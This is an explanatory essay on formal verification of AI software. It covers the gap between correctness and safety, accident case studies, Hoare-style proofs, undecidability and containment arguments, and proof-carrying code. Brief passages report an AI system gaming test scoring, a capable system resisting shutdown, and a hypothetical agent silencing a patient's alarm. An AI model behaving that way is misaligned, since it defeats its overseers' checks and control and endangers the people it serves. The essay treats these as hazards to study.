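# Verifiably correct AI behaviour: how it can be obtained, and why correct is not the same as safe

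## What does it mean for AI software to behave correctly?

Software behaves correctly when it meets its specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, against which someone can check it. A program without a specification can be slow, annoying or surprising to its users, but nobody can show that it is incorrect. The same holds for software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) defines "verified AI" as the goal of designing AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically specified requirements. Somebody has to write those requirements, and much can go wrong in writing them, before any checking starts.

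### An invented insulin pump

The following example is an invention, and its numbers are for illustration, not for medical use. A small program runs inside an insulin pump. Every five minutes it reads the patient's blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and sets a dose of insulin. Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too much of it can push glucose dangerously low, and too little leaves it dangerously high. The specification has two clauses: the dose never exceeds 5 units, and the dose is zero whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL. With *g* for the reading and *d(g)* for the dose:

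for every *g*: *d(g)* ≤ 5, and if *g* < 70 then *d(g)* = 0.

The program may assume that *g* is a whole number from 20 to 600, the range of the sensor. Such an assumption about the input is called a precondition, and the guarantee about the dose is called a postcondition.

The shortest possible program for this pump sets the dose to 0 for every reading. It meets the full specification, because the dose never exceeds 5 and is 0 whenever the reading is below 70, and the proof takes two lines. But the program is useless to the patient, who would get no insulin.

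An engineer could add a clause that requires at least 1 unit when glucose is above 250, and the always-zero program would then fail. But a program that gives 5 units at every reading of 70 or more would pass, because no clause limits the total. Since the pump doses every five minutes, that program could deliver 60 units in an hour. A program is correct only relative to a specification, and each repair of the specification changes which programs count as correct.

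In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give a textbook example of the same problem. A robot vacuum cleaner that is designed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. They write that such errors are ubiquitous, and that people who verify software commonly find that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

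### Verification and validation

There are therefore two kinds of checking: verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification, and the system built to it, give people what they needed. Russell and colleagues summarise verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?" The always-zero pump passes verification but fails validation because it doesn't give patients what they need. Safety is a separate property. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) distinguishes it from reliability, defining a safe system as one that does no harm and a reliable system as one that does the right thing.

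The same two questions appear in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its glossary defines validation by the needs of "the user, developer, or society", and those needs can differ. For example, a patient may want fewer alarms at night than the hospital does. The glossary also counts qualitative justifications as verification, along with quantitative ones and guarantees. Formal verification is narrower and means checking by mathematical proof.

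*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical device software, defines a requirement as any need or expectation for a system, stated or implied, and a specification as a document that states requirements. The always-zero pump can meet its specification and still fail a requirement, because the need for it to treat diabetes was implied and never written down. The FDA notes that many textbooks and articles use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, but it
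distinguishes them and treats testing as one of many verification activities.

The guidance also reports that the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and that 192 of those failures came from defects introduced by changes made after the software's initial production and distribution. The figures are old and cover only faults serious enough for a recall, but they show why a verification result covers only the version of the program that was checked. Someone who changes the pump's code can't rely on an earlier proof without checking that it still applies.

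### Tests, proofs and guarantees

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the specification. The pump has 581 possible readings, so an engineer could try every one, and passing every test would prove that the program meets the specification. But if the program used the last ten readings instead of one, to see whether glucose is rising or falling, there would be about 4 × 10²⁷ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 140 billion years. The engineer would have to test a sample, which would not show whether the program is correct on the remaining inputs.

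A proof covers all the inputs together. If the last step of the program replaces any dose above 5 with 5, no sequence of readings can lead to a larger dose, and one can establish this from the text of the program without running it. Wing describes formal verification as proving a property once and for all over a large domain, which removes the need to try values one by one. When the property does not hold, the attempt to prove it may produce a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong, which helps engineers fix the program.

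The patient would like a guarantee, but a guarantee always has conditions. Russell and colleagues write its general form as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For the pump, φ would include the assumptions that the sensor's reading is close to the true blood glucose and that the motor delivers the dose ordered. If the sensor has drifted and reads 180 when the true value is 65, the program orders 3 units. The theorem about the program is still true, but the patient is in danger because φ was false. The patient can also be in danger when φ is true but ψ is a bad requirement, as with the program that never gives insulin.

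Further proof cannot close the second gap, because proving that satisfying ψ leads to good results would require a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable". Russell and colleagues point out that nobody has such a definition.

### Three things called AI software

"AI software" can mean code that a model has written, a trained network, or an agent that acts through tools. Checking works differently in each case, and the pump can take any of these forms.

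Suppose a programmer asks a language model, a system that can write prose and code after training on large amounts of text, for a program to control the dose from a pump. The model returns twenty lines of ordinary code. The programmer installs them, and the model plays no further part in running the pump. Each line has a fixed meaning, an engineer can find the line where the number 70 occurs, and a proof that the dose stays within 5 units is equally valid whoever or whatever wrote the code. An unreliable author is a reason to check the program, but doesn't make a given program harder to check.

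Developers train a neural network by collecting readings and doses from past patients and adjusting the network's many numerical parameters until its doses come close to those in the records. Ordinary code still does the arithmetic and can be verified, but the parameters determine the network's behaviour, and no line of code contains a rule about 70. Wing describes a deep neural network, crudely, as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write and might not be able to read. The network might give zero for every low reading in the records but 0.3 units for a reading of 64 after a steep rise, if the records held no such sequence.

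For this reason, Wing proposes making the claim depend on explicit assumptions about the data. One tries to show that model M has property P given assumptions D, which also cover data the network has not yet processed. Wing acknowledges a circularity, in that the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones the developers relied on when they built the model. Wing suggests checking D separately, for example with statistical tools, or starting with a description of the data small enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there. Either way, the claim is weaker than the one about the twenty lines of code, which held for every reading, whatever its source.

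In the third form, the patient types an instruction, such as "keep my glucose steady tonight and don't wake me." A language model receives it along with a set of tools, which are commands for reading the sensor, ordering a dose, changing the pump's settings, silencing alarms and messaging the clinic. Song and colleagues define an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little to no human oversight. Correctness here is a property of whole sequences of actions, because every dose may respect the 5-unit limit while the agent orders one each minute or switches off the low-glucose alarm to avoid waking the patient. The two-clause specification doesn't cover alarms. Checking the agent requires an account of what each tool does and how the patient's body and the clinic respond.

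Products mix these forms, so it matters which part a claim of correctness covers. For example, a proof that the code limiting the dose is correct does not show that the network proposes correct doses.

### Why AI is harder to verify than ordinary software

Ordinary software also has missing requirements and faulty sensors, but learned components lack a line-by-line design that a reviewer could read. Russell and colleagues suggest that the most salient difference may be that the correctness of traditional software is defined for a fixed and known machine, whereas AI systems, especially robots, work in environments that their designers know only in part. Engineers can work around this by proving that a system acts correctly given the information it has. For the pump, they would prove that it never orders insulin when its own estimate of glucose is below 70. Such a proof may well be practical,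 but it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is.

The language of the task can also be imprecise, as with "steady", which sets no threshold. In a conventional project, people turn wishes into requirements before the programmers begin, but an agent can start work on the wish itself, and a precise specification may never exist. Song and colleagues warn that, even for one person with fixed preferences, a subtle error in the specification can give unacceptable results if the system optimises for its literal content. They cite a documented case in which the tests became the specification. An AI system exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

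Seshia and colleagues organise the difficulties around what a verification tool needs. It takes three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The output is yes or no, according to whether S satisfies Φ in E, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample. In most traditional uses S is precisely known, because it is a C program or a circuit description. With AI, all three inputs are hard to produce, and the paper sets out five challenges:

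1. Environment modelling: find a way to describe the surroundings that still allows provable guarantees when much about them is uncertain.
2. Formal specification: find an effective method of stating the desired and undesired properties of systems with AI components, such as a module that must tell humans from other objects.
3. Modelling systems that learn: find mathematical descriptions of components that come from training on data and may change as new data arrive.
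4. Computational engines: build tools that can cope with systems of this size, generate realistic data for training and testing, and answer questions of degree as well as yes-or-no questions.
5. Correct-by-construction design: devise a method of building AI systems in which verification is part of the design, so that the finished system satisfies its specification.

The pump shows how the challenges interact. Engineers who do not know an environment well usually model it as allowing more behaviour than can really occur. This works for device drivers, but Seshia and colleagues expect it to fail for AI systems, because the tool would report too many bugs that could never happen. If the model of the patient allows glucose to drop sharply at any moment for no reason, every dose looks dangerous, and only a program that never gives insulin can pass.

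They are more hopeful about specification. They advise engineers to specify what the whole system must do, rather than what the learned component must do. For instance, a car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. The pump's 5-unit limit is a requirement of this type, and the same limit applies whether code, a network or an agent picks the dose. But the limit cannot define good treatment, and the advice is less helpful for doing that.

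The paper first appeared in 2016 and is dated in places. Its examples come from driving, and it treats a network with thousands of parameters as a serious obstacle, whereas current language models have billions. None of its five headings is specifically for instructions in everyday language, though they fit under specification. Its caution has held up better. Seshia and colleagues thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to build correct-by-construction AI systems in many settings, so they recommended also checking the system while it runs and giving it ways to recover.

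### Why the question is pressing now

AI now produces code in volumes that strain human review. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). That figure includes only code that Google's engineers have approved. The figure is the company's own, and no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

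A 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, gives some idea of the effort approval takes. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*全球近 3 万开发者洞察*), 58 per cent of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI tools produced, and 38 per cent had difficulty getting the result they intended. The extra reviewing is largely verification work. Difficulty getting the intended result is closer to a validation problem, which a faster proof tool would not remove.

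## How does a correct machine differ from a safe one?

A system is correct if it meets its specification, but its safety depends on what happens to people, property and the surroundings when it runs. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers often confuse safety with reliability because they assume accidents happen only when a component fails.

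Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. A system is safe, in her definition, if it has no accidents. She counts as an accident any event that causes a loss which nobody planned and which people find unacceptable, such as death, injury, or the loss of equipment, money, information or a mission. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, that is an accident even though the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. A correct program is a perfectly reliable component, since it always meets its specification under the stated conditions. Leveson's argument therefore applies to proved software too, which can meet its specification and still be involved in an accident.

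### All four combinations occur

Reliability and safety usually go together in commercial aviation. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the tolerated rate of catastrophic failure at about one per billion flight hours. They think the safety record of airliners justifies the way engineers assure them.

A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it delivers its product on schedule while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. Leveson explains this by distinguishing requirements, which come from the mission, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways to carry out the mission. The plant meets its production requirements but breaks a constraint.

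Behaviour can also be unreliable and safe, as when an operator ignores a prescribed procedure because following it would be dangerous. Leveson lists the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, among the accidents that happened because operators did follow the instructions from their training. Engineers can also make unreliable equipment safe by designing it to enter a harmless state when it breaks.

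The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* was operated unreliably, and in 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, the officer who normally stayed to check had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep to the schedule, and the captain had no indicator light for the doors. Water ran across the undivided car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. Counting such lapses would have given a poor estimate of the danger, because it also depended on the ship's speed, the depth of the water and the design of the deck.

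Improving reliability can make an accident worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be greater.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme, appointed a review board. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000) gives the board's findings on the lander and on two small probes lost on the same flight.

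Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that gave a signal on contact with the ground. The software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive positive readings from one leg as a landing. But a test in 1997 had shown that the sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs swung out, which on Mars would happen about 1,500 metres up. The board reconstructed the likely failure as follows:

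1. The legs swing out, and a false signal lasts long enough for two readings. The software stores the value "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The signal dies away, but the stored value remains, because no line of code resets it.
3. At 40 metres the radar triggers a check for faulty sensors. The sensor now reads correctly, so the software marks it as healthy.
4. With a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, the software shuts down the engines. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 22 metres per second.

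The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so this explanation is inferred. JPL's board had little doubt about it but could not rule out other causes. At least one leg gave a false signal long enough to cut the engines in each of two tests, which used the legs of the lander planned for 2001 at temperatures like those on Mars.

The software was correct by its own requirements, read literally, but not by those for the whole spacecraft. The spacecraft requirements prohibited any use of the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. Whoever wrote the narrower requirements for the flight software left that sentence out. The program did what the software document required: it sampled the sensors at the right rate, looked for faulty ones at the right moment and acted on two consecutive readings from a sensor marked good. No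 clause in that document required the readings to come from below 40 metres.

Leveson counts the loss as an accident in which no component failed, since the legs and the software both performed as specified. JPL's board also stresses the missing requirement, but it writes of "logic errors" in the software as well. Both descriptions are defensible. Engineers could probably have proved the software correct against the software document, but not against the original requirement if their model of the sensors allowed for a brief false signal. The failed attempt could have exposed the fatal sequence.

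The lander's code also had a plainer error. After landing, the software was supposed to switch to a spare receiver if no command arrived for a set time. But the countdown didn't start until a command had arrived, so if the main receiver was dead, the software could never make the switch. The board thought it unlikely that the receiver had failed, and a separate timed sequence could have made the switch anyway. The code was therefore incorrect, but as far as anyone knows the error did no harm.

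### The Airbus at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions under which each means of braking could work:

- Ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, extended only if both main legs were compressed, each under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots.
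- Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, deployed only if both main legs were compressed.
- Wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked only once the wheels on both legs had passed a speed that the brake computer calculated.

Such conditions have a good purpose. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can bring an aircraft down.

The control tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so they came in fast, as the flight manual instructed. A storm front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft landed with a strong tailwind. Its right leg touched the runway 770 metres from the start, but its left leg did not touch until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Between the two contacts, no condition that required both legs to be down could be met. The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact,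 got no response and called on the other pilot to help. The spoilers and reversers began to work when the left leg came down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The rest of the 2,800-metre runway was too short to stop on. The aircraft left it at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

Nothing in this sequence shows that the software failed to follow its conditions, and a proof of correctness would have confirmed that the spoilers stay shut for those nine seconds. The requirements treated compressed legs and turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft had landed, which did not work for an aircraft rolling on one leg. The software's part in the accident therefore came from a weakness in its requirements, but other factors contributed too. The commission's synopsis lists the rain and the tailwind along with the late braking, and the aircraft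 was also flying about 20 knots faster than the speed recommended for its weight.

### The Cruise robotaxi

The evidence on the Cruise accident is more limited. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the accident in a footnote. They add that Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, and that its poor initial response probably contributed to this.

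They do not say what the software was required to do after a collision. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the fault was in the code or the requirements, though the harm to the pedestrian is the same either way. If the specification required the car to clear the road after any impact, and it did so, the software was correct and the requirement was dangerous. If the specification required the car to stay put whenever a person might be underneath, either the software was incorrect or the system that interprets the car's sensors had missed the person.

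### Which questions a proof answers

Russell and colleagues group the ways an AI system can fail to perform as desired into four areas of research: verification, validity (their term for validation), security and control. Security means preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system. Control means keeping meaningful human control after the system starts operating, which they put as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

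A proof of correctness verifies that a system meets its specification. It also improves security, because it can rule out whole classes of programming error that attackers exploit. Yet Russell and colleagues caution that verification is only as strong as the assumptions beneath the specification, and an attacker can look for situations where those assumptions are false. Their definition of security also leaves out misuse by authorized users, and a correct program will carry out its owner's harmful commands as well as harmless ones.

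Human control needs its own requirements, because a command that overrides the automation is of little use if people cannot reach it in the time available. At Warsaw the crew asked for braking and the aircraft did not provide it. The A320 had an alternate mode in which the brakes worked regardless of wheel speed, but the crew had to select it with a separate switch, and they had nine seconds. It is uncertain whether that mode would have saved the aircraft on a flooded runway.

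Russell and colleagues see a further difficulty with more capable AI. If a system selects whichever actions best complete its task, avoiding being switched off is a natural subgoal, because the system can't complete the task once it is off. A proof that the system always finishes its task would not rule out this behaviour, and in the worst case the proof would hold because the system resists shutdown. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist being shut down or altered. Russell and colleagues thought that work on designing such systems looked tractable, but they presented it as a research topic and offered no finished method.

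### "Safety" in the logician's sense

Papers on verification often announce proofs of "safety properties", and the term there is narrower than in ordinary speech. Logicians treat a run of a system as a sequence of states, which may be endless. A safety property states that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite moment, and no later event can repair it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the good thing may still come. With □ for "at every moment" and ◇ for "now or at some later moment", the simplest forms are:

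safety: □ ¬*bad*

liveness: ◇ *good*

Leveson gives the example of an automatic train whose doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. This requirement is a safety property, and a train whose doors never open satisfies it, as does a train that never leaves the depot. A machine that does nothing satisfies every property that only forbids actions, which is why the insulin pump that never gave insulin could meet its specification. Leveson similarly writes of engineering that the surest protection against accidentally detonating a nuclear bomb is not to build one.

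A liveness property rules out the idle machine. An example is the requirement that whenever the train has stopped at a platform, its doors eventually open. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so doors that open a week later would comply. If the engineer writes "within five seconds" instead, the idle train still fails, but the requirement becomes a safety property in the logician's sense, because after five seconds an observer can tell that the train has broken it. The rule that Mars Polar Lander's engines must stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown was also a safety property in this sense.

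The logician's distinction between safety and liveness properties does not match the distinction between what is and isn't dangerous to people. Another constraint on Leveson's train is that the doors must open anywhere for an emergency evacuation. Without a deadline, this is a liveness property, yet for passengers in a burning carriage it matters more than anything else the doors do. It also conflicts with the rule about platforms, so engineers have to decide which rule takes priority and when. A claim that all of a system's safety properties have been proved may mean only that the system never performs a forbidden action.

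### What a safe machine needs in addition

Some hazards go unidentified. Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm or another undesired outcome, and they warn that the search for hazards is not an exact science. Removing one hazard can also introduce another. For example, a fire-suppression system reduces the danger of fire, but engineers must then consider what happens if it fails. AI adds further hazards because when a system takes over work that used to need human language or judgement, its mistakes can damage personal wellbeing, relationships and society as well as bodies and property.

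Showing that a program does what its specification requires does not show that it does nothing else, so side effects need a separate check. Bloomfield and Rushby call this check "innocuity". It requires that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable impact. Their example is a programmer who needs only the trigonometric functions from a software library but installs the whole library.

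People are part of the system too. The *Herald*'s crew had changed their routine under time pressure, and nobody who planned the harbour, the cargo or the timetable saw how their decisions combined. People also decide which losses are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused 320 deaths a year in Germany, which then had about 3,200 traffic deaths a year. On that view, a car ten times safer than a human driver would still not be safe enough, and analysing its code could not settle whether Diess was right.

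### Can safety be written into the specification?

The natural objection to Leveson is that an unsafe system that meets its specification merely has an incomplete specification. If the chemical plant must not release toxins, engineers can write that down, and a plant that leaks is then incorrect. Safety engineering, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, works largely in this way. Engineers look for hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and repeat the process until they have a set of requirements that should keep the system safe in its assumed environment. They then have to establish a chain of claims:

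- if the environment is as assumed and the system meets its requirements, no unacceptable harm follows;
- any system that meets the specification meets the requirements;
- the program meets the specification, and anything extra in it is harmless.

If every link holds, a correct machine is a safe one. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the links below the top one as verification, which can in principle be perfectly accurate. The top link is validation, and they don't claim that it can be perfectly accurate too. They add that identifying what to assume about the environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the work.

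Mars Polar Lander supports the objection. The spacecraft's requirements included the sentence that would have protected it, and checking the software requirements against them could have revealed that the software requirements left it out. JPL's board concluded that a routine test would have caught the fault if protection against false signals had been a software requirement. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they had no concerns after the manufacturer described the design and tests. They lacked a rigorous check that the program dealt with this hazard.

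A better specification at Warsaw could have let the reversers deploy with one leg compressed, which would have started the braking sooner. But it would also have let them deploy on an aircraft that had only brushed the runway and was about to climb away. Engineers have to weigh that danger against the danger of late braking, and a proof can then confirm only that the program implements their choice.

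The Cruise accident suggests a rule that the car must not move while a person is underneath it, which is easy to state but hard to apply. Conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of every critical component, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for systems that learn from data. They prefer to restrain such a system with a simpler program around it, but they acknowledge that on the road it is hard to build one that does not itself rely on machine learning to perceive its surroundings. A proof that the car follows the rule would therefore show only that it does not move when it estimates that a person is underneath it, and the pedestrian's safety would still depend on that estimate being right.

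## How is a program proved correct, and can every program be?

A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification on every input that the precondition allows. Thomas (2017), in *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Turing began with the example of a long addition, where someone else can check each column separately if the person adding writes down the carry digits. He proposed checking programs the same way, by stating what should be true each time the computer reaches certain points in the program. Little came of this until the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out a general method that most tools for proving programs correct still build on.

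### Proving that a function finds the largest number

The following function receives a list *a* of *n* whole numbers, numbered from a[0] to a[n−1], and returns the largest.

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

It sets *m* to the first number, goes through the rest, and replaces *m* with any larger number it finds. The precondition is n ≥ 1, because an empty list has no largest number. The postcondition has three clauses: *m* occurs in the list, no number in the list is greater than *m*, and the list is the same as before. Without the last clause, a function could overwrite every number with 0, return 0 and count as correct. No line of this function writes to the list, so the proof only has to deal with the other two clauses.

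Hoare's notation for such a claim is {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Each kind of statement has its own proof rule. For the assignment i := i + 1, whatever should be true of i afterwards must be true of i + 1 beforehand. So for i ≤ n to be true after the assignment, i + 1 ≤ n must be true before it.

Loops are harder, because the number of passes depends on the list and nobody can trace them all. The method therefore uses an invariant, a statement that is true every time the computer is about to test the loop's condition. Here it is:

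1 ≤ i ≤ n, and *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers.

On the list 4, 9, 2 the computer reaches the test with i = 1 and m = 4, then with i = 2 and m = 9, and finally with i = 3 and m = 9. The invariant is true each time. To show that it is true for every list, one makes three checks:

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** At that point *i* is 1 and *m* is a[0]. The precondition gives 1 ≤ n, and a[0] is the largest of the first one number because there is no other.
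2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose the invariant is true and i < n, so that another pass begins. If a[i] is greater than *m*, the function stores a[i] in *m*, and the new *m* is greater than every earlier number. If a[i] is not greater, *m* stays as it is. Either way, *m* is now the largest of the first i + 1 numbers, so the invariant is true again once *i* has gone up by 1. And *i* cannot have passed *n*, because it was below *n* before.
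3. **At the end it implies the postcondition.** The loop stops only when i < n is false. Since the invariant says i ≤ n, *i* must equal *n*, and *m* is the largest of all *n* numbers.

These few lines cover lists of every length, and they also catch mistakes. If the programmer had written "while i < n − 1", the first two checks would still succeed but the third would fail, because the loop would stop before reaching the last number. A test would reveal this only if the largest number came last.

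The proof is not finished, because {P} C {Q} means only that if P holds at the start and C stops, Q holds at the end. An endless loop that does nothing satisfies every such claim. To prove that the loop ends, one finds a whole number that gets smaller with each pass and cannot go below zero. In this function, n − i starts at n − 1 and drops by 1 each time, so the loop ends after n − 1 passes. A proof without this step establishes partial correctness, and a proof with it establishes total correctness. A controller meant to run for ever, such as the one in an insulin pump, instead needs a proof that each cycle ends.

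Most of the ingenuity goes into finding the invariant. Once someone has written it down, the three checks are routine enough for a machine.

### How a machine does the checking

In Dafny, SPARK (a subset of the language Ada) and Verus (a tool for the language Rust), the programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariants next to the code. The tool turns them into logical formulas called verification conditions. For the list function, these are the three checks, the termination argument, and some conditions the tool adds automatically, such as that a[i] never refers to a place outside the list. An automatic solver then searches for a counterexample to each condition, for instance values of *a*, *n*, *i* and *m* for which the invariant is true before a pass and false after it. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, the condition is proved.

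At their core, these solvers take a formula built from true-or-false variables and look for values that make the whole formula true. No known method is fast on every formula, but solvers have become much better at the formulas that occur in practice. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, cite an experiment that ran ten years of prize-winning solvers on the same computer. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds. Newer solvers also reason directly about integers and arrays, which the list function requires. A solver can still stop without an answer, in which case the programmer adds an intermediate claim to help it or rewrites the code.

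Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle require more human work. Someone writes the proof as a series of steps, often using small programs called tactics to fill in the tedious parts. A small piece of code called the kernel then checks each step and accepts it only if it follows from the rules of logic, so a faulty tactic can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. Proof assistants can handle arguments far beyond what an automatic solver can manage, including proofs about whole compilers and operating systems.

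Choosing a verification tool mostly means trading effort against the strength of what the tool can prove. Fisher and colleagues place fully automatic tools at one end of the range. These can handle as much code as anyone can write, but they prove only simple properties. Proof assistants, at the other end, can prove that a program does everything its specification requires. In 2017, using them took PhD-level expertise, and they could handle programs of up to roughly 100,000 lines.

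### The objection from undecidability

Better engineering will not produce a solver that always finds the answer, because of a result that goes back to Turing's work in 1936. Some writers have concluded from this result that nobody can verify advanced AI.

Suppose a program H takes any program *p* and any input *x*, and always correctly determines whether *p* eventually stops on *x*. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D loops for ever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. Now suppose D is run on its own text. If D stops, H must have output no, and if D runs for ever, H must have output yes. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

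In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to other properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

Finding the largest number in a list is such a property. To see why no procedure can decide it, take any program *p* and input *x*, and build a new program that runs *p* on *x*, ignores the result, and then runs the list function above. The new program is correct if *p* stops on *x*, but never returns anything if *p* doesn't stop. A procedure that could decide whether any given program correctly finds the largest number in a list would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

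In 2021 Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the same construction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They imagine a containment program that must decide, for any program and any input, whether running that program on that input would harm humans. Then they build a program that runs an arbitrary computation and does something harmful if, and only if, the computation stops. A containment program that always decided correctly would again solve the halting problem. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligent machine is impossible in principle.

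In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues accept that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a stated standard. But developers could assemble an unlimited number of systems from operations already proved to meet the standard, so Melo and colleagues want alignment to be built into a system's architecture instead of checked afterwards. They also want every AI model to be built so that it always reaches a final state.

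### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that no single method can give the right verdict on every program, but people can still prove particular programs correct. For example, Rice's theorem applies to the correctness of the list function, yet the proof took three checks and a count of the remaining passes.

A checker can avoid the impossibility by accepting only programs that have a proof of correctness. It will reject some correct programs because nobody has found a proof for them, but it will never accept an incorrect one. It would reject the program that Alfonseca and colleagues construct. Their theorem rules out letting an AI write any program it likes and having an inspector pick out exactly the harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out a policy of running nothing without a proof. That policy would reject some useful programs, and it needs a formal definition of harm, which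 the impossibility argument assumes but nobody has supplied.

Developers can reduce the effort of verification by writing programs with the proof in mind. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying code that already exists, because the verifiers have to work out the intended properties from the code and its documentation. People who write the code and the proof together can choose whichever design is easier to prove. They can also restrict the language. The software company Galois created a language called Ivory for a drone and deliberately made it too weak to express every computation. Restrictions of this kind can guarantee that every program written in the language stops.

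The proposal by Melo and colleagues is not enough on its own, because some questions about a program can be undecidable even if it always stops. Running such a program shows what it does on a given input, but whether it behaves well on all of infinitely many inputs can still be undecidable. If both the inputs and the memory are finite, as on any real computer, the question is decidable in principle, because one could try every case. In practice that seldom helps, as in the example of the pump that uses its last ten readings. The same is true of a neural network of fixed size. A single pass through it always ends, and the obstacle to proving things about it is the amount of computation.

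A stricter limit is that some programs cannot be proved correct even when each program is considered individually. One example is a program that goes through all the consequences of a proof system's axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the system cannot prove this if it is strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Such examples are built to be unprovable, though, and engineers rarely need one in a pump or an aircraft.

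### Letting the producer supply the proof

Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but a machine can check a finished one by comparing each of its finitely many steps with the rules. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson wants the whole argument for trusting a system to be easy to check too, and compares it to a formal proof: "hard to construct but easy to check".

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses this asymmetry. The user of a program, called the code consumer, publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain areas of memory. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both. The consumer's computer derives from the program itself the formula that must be proved, then checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the program can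 run without further supervision of whether it obeys the policy.

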